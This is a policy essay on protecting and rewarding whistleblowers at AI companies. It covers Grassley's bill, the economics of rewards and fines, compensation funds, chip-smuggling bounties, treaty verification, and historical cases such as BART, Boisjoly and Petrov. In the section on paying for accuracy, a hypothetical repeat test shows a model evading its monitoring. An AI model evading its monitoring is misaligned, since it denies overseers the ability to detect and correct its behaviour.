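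Grassley's bill covers independent contractors, but it may miss people who test AI models for outside organisations. Such a tester might discover that a developer had published only the favourable results. Gitau and colleagues point out that she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, because she works for the testing organisation, often under a partnership in which the developer pays nothing. If she reported this and the developer cut off her access, she would probably have no claim. They propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This change would be sensible, particularly as governments come to rely more on outside auditors.

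Grassley's bill doesn't say whether it protects employees whose ordinary job is to report dangers, such as a company's own safety staff. An employer could argue that their routine test reports are not whistleblowing. California's and New York's general whistleblower laws explicitly rule out that argument, and Congress could copy their wording.

Equity is a large part of AI workers' pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The bill would double "back pay" but does not specify whether that includes shares, and a California court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

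If half of an engineer's pay is in shares, doubling only the cash half would roughly match the current pay she had lost. Leaving out equity would therefore cancel the benefit of doubling, but it might not leave her worse off. It would be a much bigger problem for a senior researcher whose unvested shares are worth many times her salary. If the company were listed on a stock market, it would help a little because a court could use the market price to value the lost shares, but the researcher would still have to show that she would have stayed long enough to receive them. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to name equity in the bill would remove much of the uncertainty.

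Someone on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A retaliation claim takes far longer, so winning her job back might be useless to a worker who has already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose that a worker who credibly shows retaliation should be allowed to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continues. A few people might bring weak claims just so they can stay, but the requirement for documentary evidence would limit this.

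Contracts can also deter workers from reporting, even those who would win in court. Under Grassley's bill, an employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask workers to sign one that appeared to forbid reporting. Many would not know the agreement was unenforceable, or would not want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban, modelled on the SEC's rule, that would make the misleading agreement itself unlawful.

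### Secrets, security and the burden on employers

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies steal trade secrets by hiring one another's staff. Such a law could also endanger the public if a worker published details that helped criminals or hostile governments reproduce a dangerous capability. Grassley's bill deals with both risks by protecting only reports made within the company or to the government.

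But the bill may not protect workers whose reports include trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity would not clearly cover an engineer who needed to include secret test data to report a danger that broke no law. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so her employer could argue that she had broken trade-secret law and lost her protection. A court might reject that argument because accepting it would defeat the bill's purpose. Extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers would settle the matter.

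Government offices can also leak, and a report about a security vulnerability may explain how to steal a model. Grassley's bill would let a worker send such a report to any member of Congress, but it sets no rules for how the recipient must store it. LawAI recommends that Congress create a hotline or designate an office that knows how to handle such information securely. Congress would do well to combine the restricted-access channel in the FRONTIER Act with the worker protections in Grassley's bill, since neither bill would provide both.

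Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure under much the same conditions as the European directive. Their proposal excludes classified information, but that exclusion is too narrow because a company's notes on how to defeat its model's safeguards are dangerous but usually not classified. A better rule would let a worker reveal that a danger exists and that the company has concealed it, but not details that would help someone cause the harm.

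The burden on employers depends on which version Congress adopts. Bullock and Arnold think Grassley's bill would burden them very little, since it requires no new tests or paperwork and doesn't stop a company from releasing a product. But it reaches far beyond the AI industry. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loans couldn't punish workers who reported a breach of lending law. Some employers would also have to pay lawyers to answer weak claims.

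Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which could mean $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and prison for managers who retaliate deliberately. There is a good case for large penalties, because American laws against retaliatory dismissal reduced workplace injuries most reliably where employers had a lot to lose. Prison is harder to justify as a first step, because it might make managers afraid to dismiss, even for good reasons, anyone who had ever raised a concern.

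They also want courts to be able to keep a worker in her job while her case continues. That could leave someone the company suspects of leaking with access to its most sensitive systems. A court could avoid this by letting the company suspend her access but ordering it to keep paying her and to let her shares continue to vest.

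## How large should a reward be, and who pays if no law was broken?

Someone who knows of a danger will report it if she expects to gain more than she loses, counting her conscience and other people's opinions as well as money. If a programme offers her a share of a fine, she reports when

*w* × *s* × *F* + *M* + *A* > *c* × *L*

- *F* is the fine the agency would collect, and *s* is her share of it.
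- *w* is the chance that her report leads to a payment.
- *M* is what doing the right thing is worth to her, in money.
- *A* is what other people's approval is worth to her. It is negative if she expects her colleagues to shun her.
- *c* is the chance that her employer retaliates, and *L* is what she would then lose.

Suppose the engineer who noticed the missing test result has $2 million in unvested shares. Whistleblowing harmed the whistleblower's career in 43 to 57 per cent of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, so a 50 per cent chance of losing the shares is a reasonable guess. Her expected loss is then $1 million, not counting lost salary or legal bills. Suppose also that she has a 10 per cent chance of an award. That estimate is generous, since the SEC receives hundreds of tips for every award it makes, but she has better evidence than most people who send tips.

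| Fine | Her share | Award | Expected payment | What *M* + *A* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30% | $300,000 | $30,000 | $970,000 |
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $0 |
| $100 million | 30% | $30 million | $3 million | −$2 million |

With the $1 million fine, the reward hardly matters, because she would still be $700,000 short even if she were certain to receive it. With the $100 million fine, the smallest share covers her expected loss, and the largest would also compensate for a good deal of hostility from colleagues. A lawyer who kept a third of the award would reduce the $3 million to $2 million.

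Some of her colleagues may have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone with that much at stake would face an expected loss of $50 million, more than the whole $30 million award.

### The largest fines in AI law

None of the main AI laws pays whistleblowers a share of the fines. If they did, the amounts would differ enormously.

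| Law | Largest fine | 30 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) | $1 million a day | $300,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | $30 million for a company with revenue of $3.3 billion |

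If California copied the SEC's formula, a whistleblower who reported a single violation of SB 53 would receive nothing, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million and the fine for one violation cannot exceed that amount. Fines under the European law could support large awards, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. A legislature that wants to pay whistleblowers out of fines therefore has to decide first how large the fines should be.

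### A large gamble or a smaller certainty

Expected payments make a reward look more attractive than it would be to most people. Suppose the engineer's total wealth is $3 million, including the shares, and that each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. (Economists call this logarithmic utility, and it is a common way to describe a moderately cautious person.) If she reports and the fine is $100 million, with a 30 per cent share, there are four possible outcomes:

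| Outcome | Chance | Her wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her shares, no award | 45% | $3 million |
| Loses her shares, no award | 45% | $1 million |
| Keeps her shares, wins the award | 5% | $33 million |
| Loses her shares, wins the award | 5% | $31 million |

If the whistleblower reported, her wealth would average $5 million, but because she dislikes risk, she would value that gamble the same as having $2.3 million for certain. That is less than the $3 million she has if she stays silent, so an expected payment of $3 million isn't enough to make her report unless her conscience makes up the difference.

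Now suppose a public fund promises to replace any shares she loses, instead of offering an award. She ends up with $3 million whatever happens, so even a weak moral motive is enough to make her report. This costs the public $1 million on average, a third of the cost of the award. For cautious people with a lot to lose, insurance is much better value than a prize. It does less for someone who would report only for a profit, and it works only if people trust the fund to pay.

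Prompt payment helps for the same reason. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the Justice Department announced a programme in October 2026 that would pay a sizeable part of a whistleblower's reward much sooner than usual. The programme covers health-care offences and fraud on government programmes.

### What economic models recommend

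The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati modelled the best size for a reward in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016). As Beri and Baker summarise it, the best reward is larger when the wrongdoer stands to gain more from breaking the law and when the whistleblower stands to lose more by reporting it.

Suppose a company could gain $20 million by skipping required safety tests, and the fine is $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will obey the law when the chance of a fine is above 20 per cent. If skipping the tests would gain it $40 million, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. To raise the chance of a fine, the programme must persuade more insiders to report, including those with more to lose, who will want larger rewards. The reward also has to rise if retaliation gets worse, because the same amount would then bring in fewer reports.

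Beri and Baker think both conditions hold in AI, because breaking a rule could give a company a large lead over its competitors, and insiders have lucrative careers in a close-knit industry. They suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the fines than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, unless the fines are large enough to make up for the lower share.

Beri and Baker point out that the reward must stay below the sanction, or the wrongdoer and the whistleblower could profit by working together. If the fine were $1 million and the reward $1.5 million, a manager and an employee could arrange a violation, report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $500,000.

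This limit means that small fines can't fund a large enough award for the engineer. With a 10 per cent chance of being paid, she would need an award of $10 million to cover her expected loss of $1 million. That award is ten times California's largest fine for one violation, so raising her share of the fine, even to 100 per cent, would not be enough. The state would have to raise the fine or cover her losses in some other way.

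Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009) that the best policy also depends on why people report. An employee who wants to prevent harm has little reason to report unless somebody will act on what she says. One with a grudge against his boss may care more about how severe the punishment is, while one who wants a clear conscience may report whatever happens next. The regulator therefore partly controls *M* in the inequality. If most safety researchers want to prevent harm, hiring investigators who understand AI might bring in more reports than spending the same money on awards.

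### When the employer can guess who reported

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an official who relies on an insider's reports to decide when to intervene but can't verify them. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the insider if the official intervenes. If the official acts only on reports, each intervention reveals that the insider has talked. The threat then keeps insiders quiet, so an absence of reports may mean that intimidation is working.

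They recommend that the official make interventions less revealing by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one. Suppose 10 of 100 companies have a whistleblower. If the agency inspects only those 10, every inspected company knows that somebody reported it. If it inspects eight of the 10 and also 18 of the other 90, only eight of the 26 inspected companies (31 per cent) have a whistleblower, so a manager who sees an inspector arrive can't be sure that anyone talked.

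Ignoring two reports in 10 would be hard to defend if the reports concerned a model that might help someone build a weapon. The agency could instead inspect all 10 companies with a whistleblower and 18 others. The chance that an inspected company has a whistleblower would then rise only to 36 per cent. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect each of them at irregular intervals. These inspections would lower *c* for every insider without paying anyone.

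Inspections do less to protect the engineer from suspicion if she has already asked her manager about the missing test, because the company will suspect her even if the inspector came by chance.

### False reports

Rewards give people a reason to make false reports. Beri and Baker, drawing on Givati, argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A company gains nothing by obeying the law if it will be fined anyway.

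Suppose a company that breaks the law has a chance *v* of being fined, and one that obeys it has a chance *f* of being fined by mistake. If the fine is *F*, obeying saves the company an average of (*v* − *f*) × *F*. With a fine of $100 million, a *v* of 30 per cent and an *f* of 2 per cent, obeying saves $28 million, so the company would not skip the tests to gain $20 million. If *f* rises to 20 per cent, obeying saves only $10 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable. Raising *f* weakens deterrence as much as lowering *v* by the same amount.

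Beri and Baker are right about this, but they worry too little about the number of reports. They note elsewhere that the SEC already has too few staff to sift its tips, and bad tips take up time that could go to good ones. Paying only after the agency has proved a violation helps, because an invented report will usually earn nothing. A programme that pays for warnings about lawful dangers loses much of that protection.

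### Waiting for a larger fine

A fine that grows each day also gives insiders a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a company's violation adds $1 million a day to its eventual fine, as it could under the FRONTIER Act, and an insider who cares only about money will receive 30 per cent of the fine. After *t* days, waiting one more day adds $300,000 to her award. But if a colleague reports first, she loses the *t* × $300,000 she could already have claimed. If *h* is the daily chance of that, she gains on average by waiting another day as long as *h* × *t* is less than 1.

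If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody else reports, the whistleblower does best by waiting 100 days, by which time the award has grown to $30 million. Cutting her share from 30 to 10 per cent would not make her report sooner, because it reduces both her gain from waiting and the award she risks losing by the same proportion.

A better remedy is to stop the award from growing. The law could calculate it from the fine as it stood 30 days after the whistleblower first had good grounds for suspicion. She would have time to rerun a test or look for an innocent explanation, but would gain nothing by waiting longer. Investigators would have to establish that date, but messages and records of which files she opened would often show it. If lives were at risk, the law could also reduce the award for each further week of delay.

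Greed is only one cause of delay. At least 67 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and few had any prospect of an award. Reporting within a year may be soon enough for a fraud, but it is too slow for a model that the company plans to release next month. A fund that removes the fear of losing a salary may therefore speed up reports more than any rule about awards.

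### When nobody has broken a law

If the engineer's company has been open about its test results and has lawfully released a dangerous model, there is no fine, so a reward set as a percentage of the fine would pay her nothing, however large the percentage.

One response is to make the danger unlawful before it causes harm. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier AI, based on the one for American aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a very large model, and would need to show by experiment that it was safe before releasing it. Releasing a model without approval would be a violation even if no one was hurt. The proposal lists unauthorised use within the company as one of its main enforcement problems, and recommends stronger whistleblower protection. Insiders would be well placed to notice such use, and a fine for it could pay for a reward.

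No list of rules will cover every danger of a new technology. Rewarding warnings about the others requires someone to judge whether the danger was real, and hindsight can bias that judgement. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group wanted the precaution, while more than half of the second thought the city had been negligent.

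Hindsight can make a warning look better or worse than it was. After a disaster, a vague complaint may look like remarkable foresight. If a company fixes a problem in response to a sound warning, the warning may look like a false alarm because no disaster followed. A programme that paid only after disasters would reward people whose warnings had failed to prevent one.

**Fixed payments.** An agency could pay the same sum, perhaps $50,000, for every report that gave it new and credible evidence of a serious danger. Its technical staff would decide within weeks, before the outcome was known, so hindsight would have little effect. Exaggerating a report that already qualified would earn nothing extra, but people would still have a reason to exaggerate borderline concerns. The payment is also far too small to offset the engineer's expected loss, so it would suit contractors and others who risk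 less.

A panel of experts could look back after several years and give large prizes for the most valuable warnings. They would have more evidence than the agency had at the time, but hindsight would affect them most. One safeguard would be to show them only the evidence the whistleblower had when she reported. This would be difficult for a famous case, because they would probably already know what happened afterwards. If larger dangers earned larger prizes, whistleblowers would also have a reason to describe the worst outcome they could imagine.

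The agency may be able to pay for accuracy instead. Suppose the engineer states the chance, *x*, that an independent repeat of the missing test will show the model evading its monitoring. The agency pays her $100,000 × (1 − (1 − *x*)²) if it does, and $100,000 × (1 − *x*²) if it doesn't. Her expected payment is highest when she states the chance she believes. If she believes it is 50 per cent and says so, she receives $75,000 either way. If she says 90 per cent to sound more alarming, she receives either $99,000 or $19,000, and expects $59,000 on average.

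The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this formula in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. It works for a test that somebody can soon repeat on the same version of the model, but not for a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The agency would also have to limit the rewards to people with real evidence, because otherwise anyone could say 50 per cent and collect $75,000.

A fund could replace the salary and shares that a whistleblower loses by reporting. Exaggerating the danger would not increase her payment. An independent tribunal would decide only whether she had good grounds for her warning and whether she lost her job because of it, not whether the danger was real. A warning that proved wrong may look foolish in hindsight, so the tribunal should judge her reasons by what she knew at the time.

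The main risk is that an employee who expects to lose his job anyway will make a report so that the fund pays him. The tribunal would need to ask whether the employer had planned the dismissal before the report. The fund should also recover its money from any employer that retaliated. Otherwise the engineer's company could keep her $2 million in shares while the public compensated her for them, and a dishonest employer and employee could stage a retaliation and split the payout.

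A pool funded by a levy on developers would supply the money for any of these payments. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in a similar way, with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Suppose 20 people a year made well-founded reports about AI and half of them lost $2 million each. The pool would need $20 million a year, or $2 million from each of 10 developers.

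The levy should depend on a company's size or its use of computing power. If it rose with the number of reports from a company's staff, as American unemployment insurance taxes tend to rise with layoffs, managers would have another reason to discourage reporting. Companies that pay the levy should have no vote on claims. Since the pool's money would not depend on a disaster or a fine, the officials who ran it would have no financial reason to favor either conclusion about a danger, though they might reject too many claims if the money ran short.

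Of these options, income replacement funded by a levy looks the most useful for someone in the engineer's position. It deals with her largest loss and doesn't require anyone to predict a catastrophe. A small fixed payment could also reward useful evidence. The large prize is the hardest to justify because it depends on predicting catastrophe, the judgement people are worst at making.

### What an AI whistleblower office might do

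Beri and Baker propose a single office to receive and investigate reports about the whole AI industry. It would pay whistleblowers a share of sanctions, accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, protect its computers against intruders, and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies.

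Their most useful suggestion for uncertain dangers is an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Before risking her job, the engineer could ask whether a missing test result is enough. To help with dangers that break no law, the service would also have to advise on whether her evidence of a danger was sound. It should also record what she knew and when, which would protect her from being judged in hindsight.

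Beri and Baker think the office should perhaps not offer the same rewards to auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing. That exclusion should be narrow, because an auditor who wants to keep a client may have a stronger incentive to stay quiet. A company's own safety testers should qualify for rewards, as compliance staff do in the vehicle-safety programme.

They also advise introducing the programme gradually, because companies facing very high rewards and fines might cite them to argue against audits. This is politically sensible, but a reward too small to change anyone's decision would be a poor test of whether rewards work.

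### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

The closest thing in Congress to an AI whistleblower reward is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026). It would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get round the restrictions through intermediaries in other countries.

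The bill follows the SEC's model, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a release from Senator Mark Warner's office. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collected. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. PolicyRisk's summary of the House version, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, adds that the fine must exceed $1 million, people who report together would share the award, and foreigners could qualify.

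This kind of reward suits chip smuggling much better than a missing safety test. Smuggling is plainly illegal, shipping records can prove it, and the chips have a price. American export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled transactions worth more than $100 million. A $100 million sale could therefore bring a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million, enough to matter even to a well-paid executive.

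Collecting the fine would be harder. A shell company in another country can close before the bureau reaches it, and then the whistleblower receives nothing. Companies with American assets are easier to fine. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei that lacked the required licences. Paying whistleblowers a share of fines would therefore give them a stronger reason to report an established supplier than a smuggler who has hidden his money.

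The programme's fund would also depend on fines. Warner's office stresses that the bill appropriates no new money, so the bureau might struggle to pay for investigators in the first years, when the 60-day deadline would already apply. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who saw the chips pass through could claim an award, but American employment law might do little to protect him. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States gives to some witnesses and informants.

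The bill has wide support but is not yet law. A House committee approved its version 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May. It was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). That month Representative Tom Kean proposed adding it to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) listed three export-control measures in the House's final version of the defence bill, but not the whistleblower programme. Like the AI bills, the chip bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

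### Rewards for exposing a broken treaty

Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb thought about a similar problem during the Cold War. If countries agreed to disarm, inspectors might miss a secret weapons programme, but its scientists and technicians would know about it. Leo Szilard suggested rewarding people who exposed violations. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project in 1944, later promoted what he called societal verification. He proposed that countries that signed a treaty pass laws giving their citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority.

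The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people the project needs. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 92 per cent for a project with 500 people and 22 per cent for one with 50. Colleagues don't decide independently, since a government that frightens one scientist probably frightens the others too, but a large project is still harder to hide than a small one.

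Beri and Baker apply the same reasoning to international agreements on AI. A country might secretly break an agreement to limit AI development while its rivals kept to it. An international whistleblower programme would make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. Beri and Baker cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues and by Harack on how countries could verify compliance with such agreements.

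A share of the fine is unlikely to work as a reward here, because a government that breaks a treaty may refuse to pay the fine. The member countries would have to finance a reward fund in advance. Money would also matter less than safety. The insider's loss, *L*, could include prison or death for herself and punishment for her family, and an award is of little use to someone who can't leave the country to spend it. The programme would need secure ways to report and a promise of asylum for the whistleblower and her relatives.

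It would also need unusually careful checks for false reports. A government could send a fake defector to accuse a rival of running a secret AI project, hoping that inspectors would reveal the rival's technology or force the rival to stop work. The authority could reduce this risk by first looking for independent signs, such as electricity use or chip purchases, and paying only once inspectors had confirmed the breach.

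Even a well-run programme might become less effective over time. If AI systems take over more of the research, a government could run a secret project with far fewer people, leaving fewer who might report it.

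## What can honours, defence funds and public support do?

Professional societies, colleagues and private donors can support a whistleblower without waiting for a new law. Their support takes four main forms, which offset different losses.

| Social reward | Main loss it offsets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public honour | Damaged reputation, doubt about whether reporting was right | An award from a scientific society |
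| Professional backing | Isolation, an employer's claim that she is incompetent or disloyal | Engineers who investigate and confirm her warning |
| Help with work | A blocked career | Retraining, an introduction to a new employer |
| Private money or legal aid | Legal bills, lost pay | A grant from a defence fund |

### Life after a disclosure

Kate Kenny and Marianna Fotaki led the research for *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, which tried to estimate whistleblowers' financial losses. Their team surveyed 92 people who had left or changed jobs because they reported wrongdoing, and interviewed 58. In the survey, lost income and new expenses averaged about £217,000 per person.

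Of the 60 people who gave their earnings from before and after, 40 earned less and 11 earned more. Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. Of the 40 people who estimated their legal costs, five had spent less than £1,000 and ten had spent more than £100,000. About 40 per cent of those who answered had put over 1,000 hours into their cases, roughly six months of full-time work.

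The researchers found these people mainly through advocacy groups and personal contacts. They think the survey may understate whistleblowers' losses, because its respondents were unusually well connected. It could also overstate them, since someone who quickly finds a good new job has less reason to contact an advocacy group. By design, the survey also left out whistleblowers who kept their jobs.

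Only three of the 58 interviewees had no trouble with the costs of speaking up. Some who settled with their employers were disappointed to receive neither an admission nor an apology. A public honour could supply some of that acknowledgement, but it wouldn't cover living expenses.

Kenny and Fotaki (2021), in *The costs and labour of whistleblowing*, argue that ethicists focus too much on whether workers have a duty to speak up. They think the people a whistleblower speaks up for have a duty to protect her. In engineering, those who have tried to meet that duty have often been other engineers.

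### The BART engineers

Around 1970, engineers were building Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a railway around San Francisco with automatic train control. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* describes how three BART employees came to distrust the control system. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, sent his managers a series of critical memos, one of which predicted that a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours. Blankenzee, a programmer, wrote similar memos, and his superiors warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer, thought BART and its consultants were supervising the tests unprofessionally.

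Late in 1971 they took their concerns to a member of BART's board, Daniel Helix, who later released the story to the press. The board backed its managers in February 1972. About a week later, BART told the three men to resign or be fired. They refused to resign, and BART fired them without giving written reasons.

That October, three weeks after the railway opened, a control system failure made a train overrun a station, injuring several passengers. A state inquiry and a panel of engineers broadly confirmed the warnings. The inquiry's report did not mention the men whose warnings had led to it.

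A state engineering society investigated the dismissals and concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, but it did not carry out its plans for a court case. The engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a much larger professional body, filed a brief in their support. The IEEE asked the court to rule that every engineer's contract includes an implied duty to protect public safety, so that an employer breaks the contract by dismissing an engineer for fulfilling that duty.

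Shortly afterwards BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000. The engineers accepted, partly because they were short of money and partly because they had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. As a result, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument.

An IEEE committee gave the three engineers its first award for public service in 1978, six years after their dismissal. Each received a certificate and $750. The court brief probably helped them more, though the timing of BART's settlement offer doesn't prove that the brief caused it. A grant for living expenses in 1973 might have helped even more, because it could have let them hold out for a ruling that protected other engineers.

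### Roger Boisjoly

Boisjoly, the booster engineer who opposed the *Challenger* launch, received recognition much sooner. According to the Online Ethics Center, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988, two years after the disaster. UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle* recounts that his old university had honoured him in 1987, and that even NASA gave him a certificate of appreciation for helping the investigation.

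None of this protected Boisjoly much. After he testified, his employer, Morton Thiokol, took him off space work, according to a New York Times obituary quoted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*. Watts (1993), in *Engineer's seven years of misery for telling truth*, reports that colleagues spurned him and that he developed a serious heart condition, double vision, anxiety and depression. He could not work for five years and took seven to recover, so he probably received the AAAS award while still too ill to work.

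Boisjoly eventually became a forensic engineer and lectured on engineering ethics. The awards may have helped him build this second career, but they did not restore his earlier one. He said in a 2003 interview that NASA had tried to blackball him from the industry (Los Angeles Times, *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch*, 2012).

Political pressure did more than a medal could have for the career of his colleague Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign the approval for the launch. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told investigators about the argument the night before the launch. It put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints after members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts.

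### Honouring two officers who prevented a nuclear war

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gives a $50,000 award to people who received little recognition when they acted. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, pays for the prizes, according to the institute's *Future of Life Award*. The first two awards went to Soviet officers who had already died.

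Vasili Arkhipov was aboard the submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, when American ships dropped small depth charges to make it surface. Davey (2017), in *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored*, recounts that the crew had not heard from Moscow for days and that the captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo. The launch needed the agreement of three officers, including Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded the captain to surface. His family received an award in his honour 55 years later to the day.

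In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Procedure required him to report an attack. Although he could not be sure, he told his commanders it was a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning (Tegmark, 2018, *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*). His daughter collected the $50,000 award 35 years after the incident.

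Each man refused to take a dangerous step when his job gave him a say in the decision. Neither was a whistleblower, because neither exposed wrongdoing or a hidden danger. Their closest equivalent at an AI company is an executive who refuses to approve a model's release, and that person may need encouragement as much as the engineer who reports a missing test.

Tallinn hopes that the award will produce more such people. He said in 2017 that this century's technologies could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". At Petrov's ceremony, Beatrice Fihn, who campaigns for a ban on nuclear weapons, warned against relying on "luck and heroes". Her warning is more useful to anyone designing a safety system, because Petrov acted partly on gut instinct and another officer might have followed the procedure. B-59 at least had a rule that let one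 officer stop a launch.

The prize can't have influenced Petrov or Arkhipov. Petrov used to say that he was just doing his job, and Arkhipov's daughter said much the same of her father. The prize can only help by changing how people who hear their stories later behave, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

### Do honours change behaviour?

The best experiment on symbolic awards concerns Wikipedia editing, which is much less dangerous than whistleblowing. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, studied 4,007 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. Each month for 11 months, about 150 randomly chosen newcomers received the "Edelweiss with Star", which consisted of a small picture on their personal page and a place on a public list of winners. The award came with no money, and it could not help the editors' careers because they used pseudonyms.

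The following month, 42 per cent of the winners were still active, compared with 35 per cent of the other newcomers. The gap was smaller for work on articles alone (36 per cent against 32), but winners remained more active in each of the next four quarters. Gallus suggests that the award made them feel part of the community.

The experiment with encyclopedia editors is good evidence that recognition from respected peers can keep people committed to useful work, but it is weak evidence about whistleblowing. Editing an encyclopedia takes an evening, and the community welcomes it. The award also came as a surprise, so the experiment measured how winners behaved afterwards, not whether the hope of an award attracts anyone. Most whistleblowers report only one case in their lives, so there is little later reporting for an honour to encourage.

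Gallus also cites a field experiment by Lacetera and Macis in which medals promised in advance increased blood donations, but only when the organisers presented them publicly. That is a problem for a whistleblower who needs to stay anonymous.

The Wikipedia result applies more directly to routine safety work. Engineers could regularly thank colleagues who report a worrying test result early, when reporting it is still an ordinary part of the job. If managers chose whom to thank, they might favour people whose concerns were cheap to fix, so other engineers should choose.

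Practical help probably matters more than praise to someone facing a serious loss. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, found 15 studies in which people were less willing to report when they stood to lose money, their job or something else they valued. In one, by Oelrich, the prospect of losing money reduced willingness more than the prospect of gaining money increased it. All 15 studies measured only what people said they would do.

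### Help for AI insiders

*AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), compares three organisations that offer money and free legal advice.

| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | AI safety | Technology, including AI | Technology, health care, companies, government |
| Where | United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Fees of outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
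| Living costs during a case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help with changing career | No | Yes | Yes |

All three will advise people before they disclose anything, and let them stay anonymous in the first conversation. LASST does not require whistleblowers to prove financial need, according to AIWI's *LASST*. This matters to an engineer whose wealth is in shares she can't sell. LASST prefers to pay bills after they arise, though it can make grants in advance. Its fund may no longer be running. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it inactive in April 2026, although AIWI still lists it.

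AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. It does not say how large the funds are or how many people they have helped, so an insider can't judge whether the funds could support several expensive cases at once.

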